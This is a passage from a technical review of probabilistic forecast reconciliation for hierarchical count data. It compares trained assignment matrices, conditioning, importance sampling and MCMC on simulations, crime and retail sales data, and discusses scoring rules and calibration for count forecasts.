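The second simulation has seven daily series with values of 0 or 1 and a weekly total. Zhang and colleagues generated the weekly total from a seasonal model with a mean between 2.5 and 4.5, then assigned the sales to days, with later days more likely to get a sale. They used logistic regression for the daily base forecasts and a Poisson model with a changing mean for the weekly ones.

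SDFR had the best joint score, but its lead over bottom-up was only 0.03. The difference was statistically significant because the test uses ranks, and SDFR was slightly better often enough over 1,000 repetitions (average rank 1.95 against 2.26). Score differences look small here because even the true distribution spreads its probability over many combinations. A forecast giving all 128 coherent points equal probability would score 99.22. Bottom-up improves on this by 1.45 and SDFR by 1.48, while top-down does worse than equal probabilities.

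SDFR beat the base forecasts for the last four days of the week but not for the first three. The chain ran from the first day to the last, and the algorithm adjusts the early days most often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these repeated adjustments may have added noise. For the weekly total, the empirical distribution significantly outperformed all the other methods, so the weekly base model was probably poor.

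**Crime in Washington, D.C.** The third experiment uses weekly counts of reported crimes in 231 census tracts from 2014 to 2022. Four weeks form a "month", so each tract has a temporal hierarchy with four bottom series and one total. Fewer than 1% of the weekly counts exceed 2, and Zhang and colleagues set these to 2. In some tracts they allowed only 0 and 1. They evaluated 16 monthly forecasts for each tract, 3,696 in all.

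DFR was significantly better than all the other methods for the weekly counts, with a score of 34.25 against 34.34 for bottom-up. For the whole hierarchy, DFR and bottom-up did not differ significantly. DFR's average score was 0.10 worse, but its average rank was slightly better (2.45 against 2.47).

The M5 dataset, from a forecasting competition, records daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in three US states. Zhang and colleagues kept the products that never sold more than four units a day in any store and had a long enough record. This gave 665 hierarchies, each with stores at the bottom and a state at the top. They trained SDFR on 730 one-day-ahead forecasts for each hierarchy and tested it on the last 28 days.

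SDFR again had the best joint score, 0.24 better than bottom-up but only 0.01 better than the empirical distribution. For individual stores, the empirical distribution scored slightly better, 23.82 against 23.83. Zhang and colleagues attribute the empirical distribution's success to weak dependence between one day's sales and the next. When yesterday's sales barely help predict today's, the base forecasts change little, and a trained matrix can do little more than recover the past frequencies.

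### Does training correct the dependence?

Zhang and colleagues argue that training a map has an advantage over conditioning because it can correct errors in the base forecast, including missing dependence between the series. This matters because good models for several dependent count series are hard to build. The training data contain the combinations of counts that occurred, which show how the series move together.

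The cakes show that this can work. Suppose the base forecast is the same every week, but the two kinds tend to sell together, so that $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$ each have a true probability of 0.4 and the other two coherent points have 0.1 each. The following permitted moves recover these probabilities exactly:

- Send 90% of the probability of $(0,1,0)$ and of $(1,0,0)$ to $(0,0,0)$, and the remaining 10% to the other nearest point.
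- Send all the probability of $(0,0,1)$ to $(0,0,0)$.
- Send all the probability of $(1,1,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,2)$ to $(1,1,2)$.
- Split the probability of $(0,1,2)$ and of $(1,0,2)$ equally between their two nearest points.

The orders for the two kinds of cake were independent in the base forecast and now have a correlation of 0.6. The expected Brier score, again multiplied by 100, falls from 75 for bottom-up to 66, the lowest possible. Conditioning on the same base forecast gives a correlation of 0.31, and would give the same value even if the two kinds never sold together.

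The binary simulation supports the argument. Its hidden variables have a correlation of about 0.5, so the two bottom series take the same value about two thirds of the time. In the long run, $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,2)$ each have a probability of about $1/3$, and the other two points about $1/6$ each. A forecast of $1/4$ for every point would score about 2.8 worse because it ignores the dependence. DFR beat bottom-up by 1.63, so training seems to have recovered more than half of that difference. The comparison is rough because the actual forecasts changed with each new observation.

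But this simulation favours the method, because the dependence is strong and constant over time and only 22 shares have to be estimated from 300 past forecasts. The other three experiments had many more shares to estimate.

| Experiment | Permitted shares in the largest hierarchy | Past forecasts for training | Lead over bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary simulation | 22 | 300 | 1.63 |
| Weekly simulation | 1,312 | 532 days (76 weeks) | 0.03 |
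| Washington crime | 9,342 | not stated | −0.10 |
| M5 sales | 25,420 | 730 | 0.24 |

In the weekly simulation, each joint outcome spans a week, so the 532 days appear to contain only 76 outcomes. The nine years of crime data contain about 117 separate four-week periods, including those used to fit the base models and evaluate the forecasts. The largest M5 hierarchies have about 35 permitted shares for each past forecast.

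These counts somewhat overstate the risk of overfitting, because the shares can't be negative and must sum to one, and probability can't move far. Many shares also concern points that almost never have any probability, such as four sales in every store and a state total of zero. Still, the crime result looks like overfitting, because DFR did slightly worse than bottom-up on new data but can't have done worse on its training data. The difference on new data could be chance.

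Most of the improvement over the base forecasts comes from making them coherent rather than from training. Bottom-up achieves 91% of DFR's improvement in the joint score in the binary simulation, 98% in the weekly simulation and 97% in the M5 data, and it improves the score more than DFR does in the crime data. The base forecasts score badly mainly because they give so much probability to impossible combinations, and any coherent method corrects that.

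The experiments also omit the two most relevant competitors, conditioning and a joint model of the bottom series. Without conditioning, they can't show that training a map is better. The bottom-up forecasts all assume independence, although Zhang and colleagues note that a bottom-up method could learn the dependence between the bottom series, and Hu and Kang list joint models of these series among the current ways to produce coherent distributions. If the main problem is missing dependence, a joint model addresses it directly, without spreading probability over incoherent points and then learning where to move it. However, it would not use the separate forecast of the total, and DFR's largest improvement in the binary simulation was for the total.

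## Large hierarchies and hierarchies that mix counts with continuous series

Zhang and colleagues trained their method on hierarchies with at most seven bottom series. An assignment matrix needs a column for every combination of counts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of bottom series.

### How fast the domain grows

If each of $m$ bottom series can take the values 0 to $D$, there are $(D+1)^m$ coherent points. Their total can take $mD + 1$ values, so the complete domain has $(D+1)^m (mD+1)$ points. Four shops that each sell up to four units give 625 coherent points and 10,625 points in all. Zhang and colleagues report these sizes for the largest hierarchy in each experiment, along with the time to train the method once on a six-core desktop computer.

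| Experiment | Bottom series | Highest bottom count | Coherent points | All points | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary simulation | 2 | 1 | 4 | 12 | 0.1 |
| Weekly simulation | 7 | 1 | 128 | 1,024 | 1.6 |
| Washington crime | 4 | 2 | 81 | 729 | 311 |
| M5 sales | 4 | 4 | 625 | 10,625 | 1,558 |

(Their table labels the larger number "incoherent domain", but it includes the coherent points.)

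The weekly simulation has more points than the crime data, but training on it was almost 200 times faster because the stepwise method splits the week into small hierarchies. Even the stepwise method took 26 minutes for the M5 sales. With eight shops instead of four, the complete domain would have about 12.9 million points.

The M5 experiment covered 665 products, each in a separate hierarchy. A joint forecast of whether each product sells at all and how many products sell would have $666 \times 2^{665}$ points, or about $10^{203}$. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their methods only for small and moderate hierarchies. They attribute this limit to modelling a high-dimensional discrete distribution, not to their algorithm in particular.

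This is true of a distribution with arbitrary dependence, but independent forecasts for 665 products consist of only 665 probabilities. We can find the distribution they imply for the sum by adding one product at a time, which is the convolution that Comiskey uses. This takes fewer than half a million multiplications. Multiplying the result by the forecast of the total and rescaling gives the exact conditioned distribution of the total. Conditioning therefore works for hierarchies that are far too large for an assignment matrix. Sampling extends it to forecasts that are continuous or exist only as simulated outcomes, and to series that belong to several overlapping groups.

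### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu drew their samples by *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC), which takes a random walk through the possible outcomes. In its simplest form, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, each step proposes a small change to the current bottom values. If the new values have a higher conditioned probability, the walk moves to them. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old one.

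In the cake example, the products of the base probabilities were 0.125 for no orders and 0.075 for one order of each kind. The walk always accepts a proposed move from $(1,1,2)$ to $(0,0,0)$, and accepts the reverse move with probability $0.075/0.125 = 0.6$. In the long run it spends 41.7% of its time at $(0,0,0)$, which matches the probability given by conditioning. The algorithm uses only ratios of these products, so it doesn't need their sum over all coherent points.

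The walk is slow because each step depends on the one before. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani programmed it for a three-series hierarchy with normal forecasts, and 10,000 draws took about 4 seconds. Importance sampling, which handles all the draws at once, produced and weighted 100,000 draws in about 0.014 seconds. A faster programming language would probably narrow this gap, but the walk would still have to take its steps in order.

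### Importance sampling, one level at a time

*Importance sampling* draws from a convenient distribution, here the bottom-up one, and corrects the result with weights. Each draw of the bottom values gets a weight equal to the probability, or density, that the upper forecasts give to its sums.

A single round of weighting works badly in large hierarchies because very few draws agree with all the upper forecasts at once. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani therefore proposed *bottom-up importance sampling* (BUIS), the algorithm that Comiskey used for comparison, which handles one upper series at a time. Suppose the baker opens a second shop with the same two cakes and the same forecasts, and also forecasts the two shops' combined orders.

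1. Draw 100,000 pairs of orders for each shop from the cake forecasts.
2. Weight each of the first shop's pairs by the probability that the shop's forecast gives to its sum, which is 0.5, 0.2 or 0.3.
3. Draw 100,000 new pairs from the old ones, with replacement and with chances proportional to the weights. About 41,700 of them now have no orders, compared with 25,000 before.
4. Do the same for the second shop.
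5. Put the two shops' pairs side by side, so that each row holds four counts. Weight each row by the probability that the forecast for both shops gives to its sum, and resample the rows.

In a taller hierarchy, BUIS repeats the last step at each level up to the top. Each round of weighting and resampling multiplies the distribution of the draws by one upper forecast, so the final rows are approximately a sample from the conditioned distribution. If a forecast exists only as simulated outcomes, BUIS estimates the weights from the frequencies of those outcomes, or from a smoothed density if the series is continuous.

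BUIS assumes that all the base forecasts are independent and requires the hierarchy to be a tree, in which each series belongs to only one series at the next level. Weekly data with totals over 2, 4, 13, 26 and 52 weeks do not form a tree, because a week belongs both to a two-week period and to a quarter. In that case, BUIS is run on the largest tree within the hierarchy, here the totals over 2, 4 and 52 weeks. A single round of weighting then applies the remaining forecasts to the resulting samples. This reduces the number of upper series in that round from 46 to 6.

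### When the weights collapse

If a few draws have nearly all the weight, resampling copies those few over and over. The usual warning sign is the *effective sample size*,

$$
\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},
$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of draw $i$. It equals the number of draws if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. For one shop's cakes, 100,000 draws are worth about 86,000. For the flour forecasts, they are worth about 65,000.

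Suppose the data error from the discussion of outliers has changed the forecast of total flour from 12 to 30 kilograms. The exact conditioned total has a mean of 16 kilograms, but the largest total among 100,000 bottom-up draws is typically about 15, so nearly all the weight falls on the few largest draws. The resampled values then put the total too low and make it look almost certain, and a histogram of them would not reveal either problem.

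Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani prove that the spread of the weights measures how far conditioning has to move the bottom forecasts. If $W$ is the weight of a random draw, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the bottom-up distribution from the reconciled one is

$$
\log E[W] - E[\log W].
$$

This is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they become more uneven. Strongly incoherent forecasts are therefore the hardest to sample, and combining them is also the hardest to justify.

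The researchers' R package, bayesRecon, checks for collapse. According to its documentation page *Mixed reconciliation*, the package warns the user if the effective sample size is below 200 or below 1% of the number of draws. If every weight is zero, the package ignores the upper forecast, according to an older help page, *reconc MixCond*. A user who overlooks the warning would then mistake a bottom-up forecast for a reconciled one.

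### Accuracy and speed

Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani tested the algorithms on hierarchies in which series add up in pairs, with 8 or 32 series at the bottom. They made the forecasts incoherent by setting every upper mean 10%, 30% or 50% above the sum of the bottom means. They used 100,000 draws for importance sampling and BUIS, and 20,000 for MCMC, which they ran in the general-purpose program PyMC. The table gives the average error in the reconciled means.

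| Hierarchy and forecasts | Method | Error at 10% | Error at 30% | Error at 50% | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 series, normal | Importance sampling | 0.13% | 0.60% | 8.96% | 0.06 |
| 15 series, normal | BUIS | 0.12% | 0.14% | 0.34% | 0.15 |
| 15 series, normal | MCMC | 0.11% | 0.09% | 0.07% | 26.8 |
| 15 series, Poisson | Importance sampling | 0.13% | 0.25% | 0.65% | 0.09 |
| 15 series, Poisson | BUIS | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.21% | 0.19 |
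| 15 series, Poisson | MCMC | 0.09% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 26.3 |
| 63 series, normal | Importance sampling | 2.78% | 16.05% | 21.61% | 0.17 |
| 63 series, normal | BUIS | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.90 |
| 63 series, normal | MCMC | 0.09% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 102.6 |

BUIS was more than 100 times faster than MCMC, and its errors were small enough for most purposes. With a million draws, its largest error in the 63-series hierarchy fell to 0.18%, while plain importance sampling still had a 20% error.

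A rough calculation for the smaller normal hierarchy shows why working level by level helps. At 50% incoherence, the bottom means sum to about 60, while the forecast of the total is about 90. This gap is 4.7 times its standard deviation, so almost no bottom-up draws come near the forecast. BUIS first moves the pairs towards their own forecasts, then the groups of four, then the total, and the remaining gap at each level is only 1.8 to 1.9 standard deviations. The problem is smaller with Poisson forecasts because a Poisson forecast with mean 90 has a standard deviation of 9.5, compared with 3 in the normal test, so a wider range of draws is compatible with it.

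(The text of the paper gives MCMC an error of about 0.4% in the Poisson test, which would make BUIS the more accurate method, but the table has 0.07% to 0.09%. Its MCMC figures for the Poisson test are identical to those for the larger normal hierarchy, so one set may be a copying error.)

The same researchers applied BUIS to 1,046 monthly series of car part sales and 50 weekly series of syphilis cases. With simulated base forecasts, it improved the interval score by an average of 0.42 for car parts and 0.09 for syphilis, again measured as a share of the average of the two scores. For syphilis, the intervals improved for periods of up to four weeks but got worse for quarters, half-years and years. This may be because BUIS treats the 46 overlapping totals as independent evidence.

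### Mixed conditioning

In a large shop, most products sell a few units a day or none, but the shop sells thousands in total. Count models suit the individual products. A normal distribution is accurate enough for the large totals and makes it easy to include correlations between the forecast errors. Zambon, Azzimonti and colleagues (2024) propose two methods for such mixed hierarchies in *Probabilistic reconciliation of mixed-type hierarchical time series*.

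*Mixed conditioning* applies importance sampling directly:

1. Draw a count for each bottom series, treating the series as independent.
2. Add the counts up to get all the upper values.
3. Weight each draw by the joint normal density of the upper forecasts at those values.
4. Resample the draws according to their weights.

The bottom values and their sums are still whole numbers. But a continuous total equals any given whole number with probability zero, so once again the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox arises and the formula depends on writing the constraint as a difference.

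The totals must be large enough for a normal distribution to describe them. The forecast of total cake orders has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.76. Replacing it with a normal forecast with the same mean and variance lowers the conditioned probability of a week without orders from 0.417 to 0.22. The normal curve peaks near one order, which was the least likely number under the original forecast.

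Assuming that the bottom series are independent is more harmful when there are thousands of them. Suppose a shop sells 3,000 products, each with a Poisson forecast of one unit a day, and a separate model for the whole shop forecasts total sales of 3,300 with a standard deviation of 300. If the product sales are independent, their total has a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of only 55, because high and low sales cancel out. Conditioning gives almost all the weight to this narrower distribution, so the reconciled total has a mean of about 3,010 and a standard deviation of 54.

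That precision is false because weather and holidays affect many products together, so real totals vary far more. Small biases also add up. If each product's forecast is too low by a tenth of a unit, which would be hard to notice, the sum is too low by 300. Azzimonti, Zambon and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor performance of mixed conditioning in high dimensions to this false independence and accumulated bias in *Reconciliation of M5 hierarchy with mixed-type forecasts*. If the upper forecasts are precise as well, they hardly overlap with the summed product forecasts, and the weights collapse.

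### Top-down conditioning

*Top-down conditioning* doesn't let the sum of the bottom forecasts compete with the upper forecasts.

1. Reconcile the upper series with each other, using the normal formula and ignoring the bottom series.
2. Draw values for the lowest upper series, such as the departments of a shop, and round them to whole numbers.
3. For each department, draw the sales of its products from their base forecasts, given that they must add up to the department's value.
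4. Add the products up to get the whole hierarchy.

The splitting step is Jeffrey's rule, so the product forecasts only determine how each department's sales are divided among its products. In the example of 3,000 products, the total keeps its mean of 3,300 and standard deviation of 300, and each product's mean rises from 1 to 1.1.

The method therefore relies on good upper forecasts, because accurate product forecasts can't correct a wrong model for the shop. It treats the products as independent within the split, so it can't represent two products that tend to sell together. It also fails when no combination of products can produce the drawn total. For example, a total of three orders is impossible to split if each kind of cake sells at most once. The package discards such draws and resamples from the rest, but stops with an error if it would have to discard more than half.

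Azzimonti and colleagues compared the methods on one day's sales in one Walmart shop from the M5 data. The hierarchy has 3,049 products and 11 upper series for departments, categories and the shop. The table gives the percentage improvement over the base forecasts, averaged over series. Negative numbers mean reconciliation made the forecasts worse. The method labelled "normal" treats all series, including product sales, as normally distributed.

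| Score | Level | Normal | Mixed conditioning | Top-down conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Upper | −23.4 | −12.6 | 0.2 |
| Absolute error | Products | −89.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Interval score | Upper | −66.2 | −73.5 | 1.6 |
| Interval score | Products | −36.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Ranked probability score | Upper | −30.7 | −25.0 | −1.3 |
| Ranked probability score | Products | −55.6 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

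Mixed conditioning made the upper forecasts much less accurate, as expected from the argument about false precision. Top-down conditioning changed the accuracy very little, so its benefit in this test was coherence. According to the accompanying text, it improved the ranked probability score at both levels, but the table shows a small loss for the upper series. One day provides only 11 outcomes for the upper series, so small differences there mean little. The full experiment by Zambon and colleagues covers ten shops, with 14 one-day forecasts for each.

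The normal method took 0.4 seconds, top-down conditioning 11 seconds and mixed conditioning 15 seconds.

### Hundreds of thousands of series

Besides reconciliation, all these methods require computing a base forecast for every series, and a large retailer may have to update about a billion forecasts for products in individual shops every day or week. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* proposes a method, e2eTD, that avoids most of this work by forecasting only the most aggregated series, about 0.3% of the hierarchy. It reconciles these forecasts with the normal formula, draws samples, rounds them and sets negative values to zero.

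The split resembles top-down conditioning but doesn't use forecasts of the bottom series. For two products and a total of $z$, the algorithm draws one of the pairs $(0, z), (1, z-1), \dots, (z, 0)$. Their probabilities come from the copula model mentioned earlier, which the researchers fit to the two products' past sales. The copula allows for dependence between the products, which top-down conditioning leaves out. However, the method has no separate forecast that could anticipate a change in one product's share of sales.

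On the M5 data, with about 40,000 series, e2eTD took about five minutes on an ordinary laptop. On the Favorita data, from another retailer, it took twenty minutes for about 300,000 series. On both datasets, it had the lowest quantile loss of the methods compared, averaged over the levels of the hierarchy. It would have come 11th out of 892 teams in the M5 competition for probabilistic forecasts. For such large hierarchies, good forecasts of the totals and a realistic split can be enough, and reconciling a separate forecast for every product may not be worth the effort.

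### Two low counts and their ratio

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described hierarchies with both discrete and continuous variables as an open question. The conditioning methods now handle sums, but *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* states that its methods don't cover the related case of two low counts and their ratio. It also notes that nobody has applied projection to forecasts that mix discrete and continuous distributions.

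Suppose the baker also forecasts the share of cake orders that are for blueberry, $R = Y_1/Y_3$. With at most one order of each kind, the share can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and it is undefined in a week without orders. A normal distribution for the share would put nearly all its probability on values that can't occur. The unscented Kalman filter would also treat the order counts as continuous.

Importance sampling could in principle weight each pair of counts by the density of the share forecast, but the result would depend on how we write the constraint, as it did for the immigration rates. The choice matters a good deal with counts this low, because writing $Y_1 = R\,Y_3$ instead of $R = Y_1/Y_3$ doubles the weight of a week with one order relative to a week with two.

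### Software

The main package for reconciling counts is bayesRecon for R. Azzimonti, Zambon and colleagues (2026) released version 1.0.2 on CRAN, the official archive of R packages, on 3 August 2026 under the LGPL, an open-source licence. The reference manual, *Probabilistic Reconciliation via Conditioning* (2026), lists the normal formula, MCMC for counts, BUIS and, for mixed hierarchies, mixed conditioning (`reconc_MixCond()`) and top-down conditioning (`reconc_TDcond()`).

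Version 1.0, released in March 2026, changed the interface considerably, so older scripts may need editing. It also added `reconc_t()`, which allows for an uncertain covariance matrix. The Python package bayesReconPy, by Biswas and colleagues, also handles mixed hierarchies. Its MCMC function accepts only Poisson and negative binomial forecasts, according to bayesReconPy's *Linear Reconciliation*.

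## Scoring reconciled count forecasts and comparing the methods

For flour, the log score could rank an incoherent forecast above the true distribution because it compared a density per unit volume with a density per unit area. Cake orders don't have this problem because both kinds of forecast assign probabilities to the same 12 points of the complete domain. The incoherent base forecast spreads its probability over these points, and a coherent forecast gives eight of them probability zero.

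### A gain that doesn't depend on the outcome

Let $p_k$ be the true probability of coherent point $k$ and $q_k$ its probability in the base forecast. The sum of the $q_k$ is $c$, the probability that the base forecast is coherent. The expected log score of the base forecast exceeds that of the truth by

$$
\sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} = -\ln c + \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k / c} .
$$

The first term on the right can't be negative because $c$ is at most 1. The second can't be negative either, because it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the truth from the conditioned forecast $q_k/c$. No forecast, coherent or incoherent, can therefore have a better expected score than the truth, so the log score is proper for counts. The argument also works for forecasts that put no upper limit on the counts, such as the Poisson.

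Conditioning replaces $q_k$ by $q_k/c$, which lowers the penalty by $-\ln c$ whichever coherent point occurs. For the cakes $c = 0.3$, so the penalty falls by 1.20. The table gives the joint log scores for each outcome. The last column uses the assignment matrix that splits every tie equally.

| Outcome | Base | Bottom-up | Conditioning | Equal splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No orders | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 1.15 |
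| One order, of either kind | 3.00 | 1.39 | 1.79 | 1.46 |
| One order of each kind | 2.59 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.53 |

All three coherent forecasts beat the base forecast in every row. The gain from bottom-up is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast of the total assigned to the observed total, which is never negative. An assignment matrix that obeys the nearest-point rule never lowers the probability of a coherent point. Reconciling in either of these ways therefore cannot worsen the joint log score, whatever the data.

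The gain is also largest where the base forecasts agree least, so a large improvement may only mean that the base forecasts were poor. In the two examples where Zambon and colleagues found rising variances, $c$ was 0.17 and 0.03, so conditioning improves the joint log score by about 1.8 and 3.5.

A similar guaranteed improvement is possible under the Brier score. Moving the 0.7 of probability on impossible points to the four coherent points, in equal shares of 0.175, lowers the joint Brier score over all 12 points by 0.19, whichever coherent point occurs. This again follows from Pythagoras' theorem, now with the probabilities as coordinates, because the adjustment is perpendicular to the set of vectors that sum to one and are zero at incoherent points. Conditioning has no such guarantee under the Brier score. It can do worse than the base forecast if it puts nearly all the probability on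 one coherent point and another occurs.

Bottom-up is a more informative rival, because it is coherent too. Conditioning improves on its log score by

$$
\ln \frac{\hat{p}_U(y_3)}{c},
$$

where $\hat{p}_U(y_3)$ is the probability that the forecast of the total gave to the observed total. Conditioning wins when this probability is above 0.3, so it gains 0.51 in a week without orders, loses 0.41 in a week with one order and ties in a week with two. If the bottom-up distribution is correct, conditioning loses 0.08 on average. If the forecast of the total is correct, it gains 0.17. Here the result depends on whether the forecast of the total contains useful information, which is the question a test of conditioning should answer.

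The log score is infinite if the forecast gave the observed outcome probability zero, and one such date makes the average over all dates infinite. This can easily happen with the empirical distribution or with a forecast estimated from a modest number of simulated draws. The Brier score avoids this problem because it never exceeds 2.

### The published comparisons again

Zhang and colleagues report Brier scores for single series as well as for whole hierarchies. A forecast for one series can't be incoherent on its own, so its score doesn't improve automatically when the forecasts are made coherent. The table shows how much their trained methods improved on the base forecasts, in Brier points multiplied by 100.

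| Experiment | Whole hierarchy | Total | Average bottom series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary simulation | 19.05 | 2.50 | −0.36 |
| Weekly simulation | 1.80 | −0.53 | 0.21 |
| Washington crime | 5.88 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| M5 sales | 7.11 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The gains for single series are much smaller. Only the binary simulation shows a large benefit from training, and in two comparisons the trained method did worse. For the total, it beat bottom-up by 2.56 in the binary simulation, 0.37 in the weekly simulation and 0.23 for M5 sales, but was worse by 0.07 for crime. The empirical distribution was harder to beat than bottom-up. It forecast the total better than the trained method by 0.56 in the weekly simulation and was within 0.01 of it for M5 sales.

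Joint scores are still necessary because scores for single series can't show whether a method has captured the dependence between them. But joint scores should be used to compare a reconciled forecast with another coherent forecast, since a coherent forecast has an automatic advantage over an incoherent one. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* mostly uses scores for single series, which avoid this advantage, but it doesn't include the bottom-up method in its comparison.

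### How far off a forecast is

The Brier score treats all wrong values alike. If nobody orders a cake, a forecaster who was certain of one order and a forecaster who was certain of two both score 2. The *ranked probability score* distinguishes them by using cumulative probabilities. If $F(k)$ is the forecast probability of at most $k$ orders and $y$ is the outcome,

$$
\mathrm{RPS}(F, y) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \big( F(k) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le k\} \big)^2 ,
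$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le k\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. The two forecasters now score 1 and 2. For a forecast that is certain of one value, the score is simply the absolute error. Each term is the squared-difference penalty for a yes-or-no event, which is proper, so the sum is proper too.

The bakery's base forecast of the total gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to zero, one and two orders.

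| Total orders | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The forecast gets its worst Brier score when the total is one order, because that was the least likely total. Its ranked probability score is no worse for one order than for zero, because every total the forecaster considered possible was within one order of one.

The difference between the scores matters more for large counts. A Poisson forecast with mean 100 gives no single value more than 4% probability, so its Brier score is close to 1 whether the forecast is right or far too high. In Comiskey's syphilis experiment, the summed state forecasts had a far better Brier score than conditioning for the national total. National counts reach 239 a week, and a Brier score over all possible values could hardly produce such a gap for counts that large. Comiskey's formula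 doesn't specify which event the forecast probability refers to, so the reported score probably uses a different definition.

Comparing normal forecasts with count forecasts requires another convention. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* gives each count the normal probability within half a unit of it. The probability below $-0.5$ must also be assigned to a count, most naturally zero. Otherwise $F(k)$ approaches a limit below 1 and the infinite sum diverges.

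The ranked probability score covers one series at a time, and the energy score with exponent 1 extends it to the whole hierarchy.

### Checking calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 0.4 happen about 40% of the time. For continuous variables, the usual check is to calculate $F(y)$ for every past outcome and draw a histogram, which should be flat. With counts, the histogram isn't flat even for a perfect forecast, because $F(y)$ can take only a few values. For the conditioned forecast of total cake orders, those values are 0.417, 0.75 and 1.

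The remedy is to spread each outcome evenly over the interval from $F(y-1)$ to $F(y)$. A week without orders is spread over 0 to 0.417, a week with one order over 0.417 to 0.75, and a week with two over 0.75 to 1. If the forecasts are correct, the histogram is flat again. A U shape means that the forecasts are too narrow, a hump means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are biased.

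In the earlier example of two fair coin tosses, conditioning changes the probabilities for the total from the correct 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0.167, 0.667 and 0.167. The histogram then has height 1.5 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle, so the check would reveal that the conditioned forecast is too narrow.

The same check can reveal missing dependence. In the earlier example where the two kinds tend to sell together, the true probabilities of zero, one and two orders in total are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The bottom-up forecast's histogram for the total has heights of 1.6, 0.4 and 1.6. Checking only the bottom series would miss this, because the forecast for each kind is perfectly calibrated.

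Coverage of prediction intervals is harder to interpret for counts than for continuous variables. A 90% interval usually runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. If a series is zero more than 5% of the time, the lower end is zero and excludes nothing, so the interval of a correct forecast contains the outcome at least 95% of the time. This affects how to read the results of Zambon and colleagues on extreme market events, assuming they built their intervals in the usual way. The sectors had no events on at least 73% of days, so coverage between 95% and 98% is about what calibrated forecasts would produce and does not suggest that the intervals were too wide. For the total, conditioning lowered coverage from 96% to 91%. On days when the forecast probability of zero events was above 5%, 96% is about right and 91% is too low, so conditioning may have made those intervals too narrow.

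### Means add up, medians need not

A joint distribution provides any point forecast a decision requires, but only some kinds, such as means, always add up. After conditioning, the mean orders are 0.417 for each kind of cake and 0.833 in total. The medians don't add up here. The median is 0 for each kind, because each has less than an even chance of an order, but the median of the total is 1, because a week without orders also has less than an even chance.

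The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, concludes that forecasters usually can't have both coherence and the smallest absolute errors. In the paper's example, two series have the same skewed distribution, a gamma with mean 2 and median 1.68. Their medians sum to 3.36, but the median of the total is 3.67 if the series are independent, 3.42 if their correlation is 0.78, and 3.83 if it is −0.66. The mean of the total is 4 in all three cases, which equals the sum of the two means.

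Percentage errors are worse, because the forecasts that minimise them are 0.69 for each of two independent series but 2.67 for their total, almost twice the sum of the two forecasts. For counts, the percentage error is also undefined when the outcome is zero. Kolassa therefore recommends judging coherent point forecasts by squared error, and accepts absolute error only for symmetric distributions, which low counts seldom have. This contradicts Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, who had recommended a measure based on absolute errors.

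In the cake example, the incoherent medians $(0, 0, 1)$ have an expected absolute error of 1.50, summed over the three series. The means have an error of 1.67, and no coherent forecast has a lower one.

Researchers who work on counts have largely accepted the argument. *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series* scores medians by their absolute error and notes that they generally don't add up, even though the joint distribution is coherent. Zhang and colleagues also derive medians and quantiles from a coherent distribution, as Kolassa proposes, and note that the means add up.

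There is more disagreement about whether to minimise an error other than squared error subject to coherence. Kolassa grants that this is possible but thinks it shows "a deep confusion about what we want". Hu and Kang use their two-store example to give a case where it is right. Suppose the manager has 85 units of stock to divide, and at the first store a unit short costs nine times as much as a unit left over. The best division is 51.1 and 33.9 units, with an expected cost of 91. The conditional means, 27.5 and 57.5, also add up to 85, but dividing the stock that way has an expected cost of 147. The numbers must add up here because they divide a real quantity, yet squared error is the wrong criterion. Kolassa's objection is convincing when different people use the forecasts for separate decisions, because the medians then don't need to add up.

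### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested conditioning and a trained assignment matrix on the same data. Zhang and colleagues left conditioning out of their experiments. Comiskey describes both methods but compares the new proposal only with conditioning.

A calculation for the cakes suggests what such a test would find in the simplest setting, where the base forecast never changes. Suppose again that the two kinds tend to sell together. Conditioning then has an expected joint Brier score of 0.692, however long the sales record. The lowest possible expected score is 0.66. A trained matrix exceeds it by at most $0.66/T$ on average, because the frequencies must be estimated from $T$ past weeks. Training therefore beats conditioning after about 21 weeks. If orders are independent, training beats conditioning after about 18 weeks, but plain bottom-up beats both. Real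 base forecasts change from week to week, so training has more to estimate, while conditioning can immediately use new information in the forecast of the total. Determining which method is better therefore requires data.

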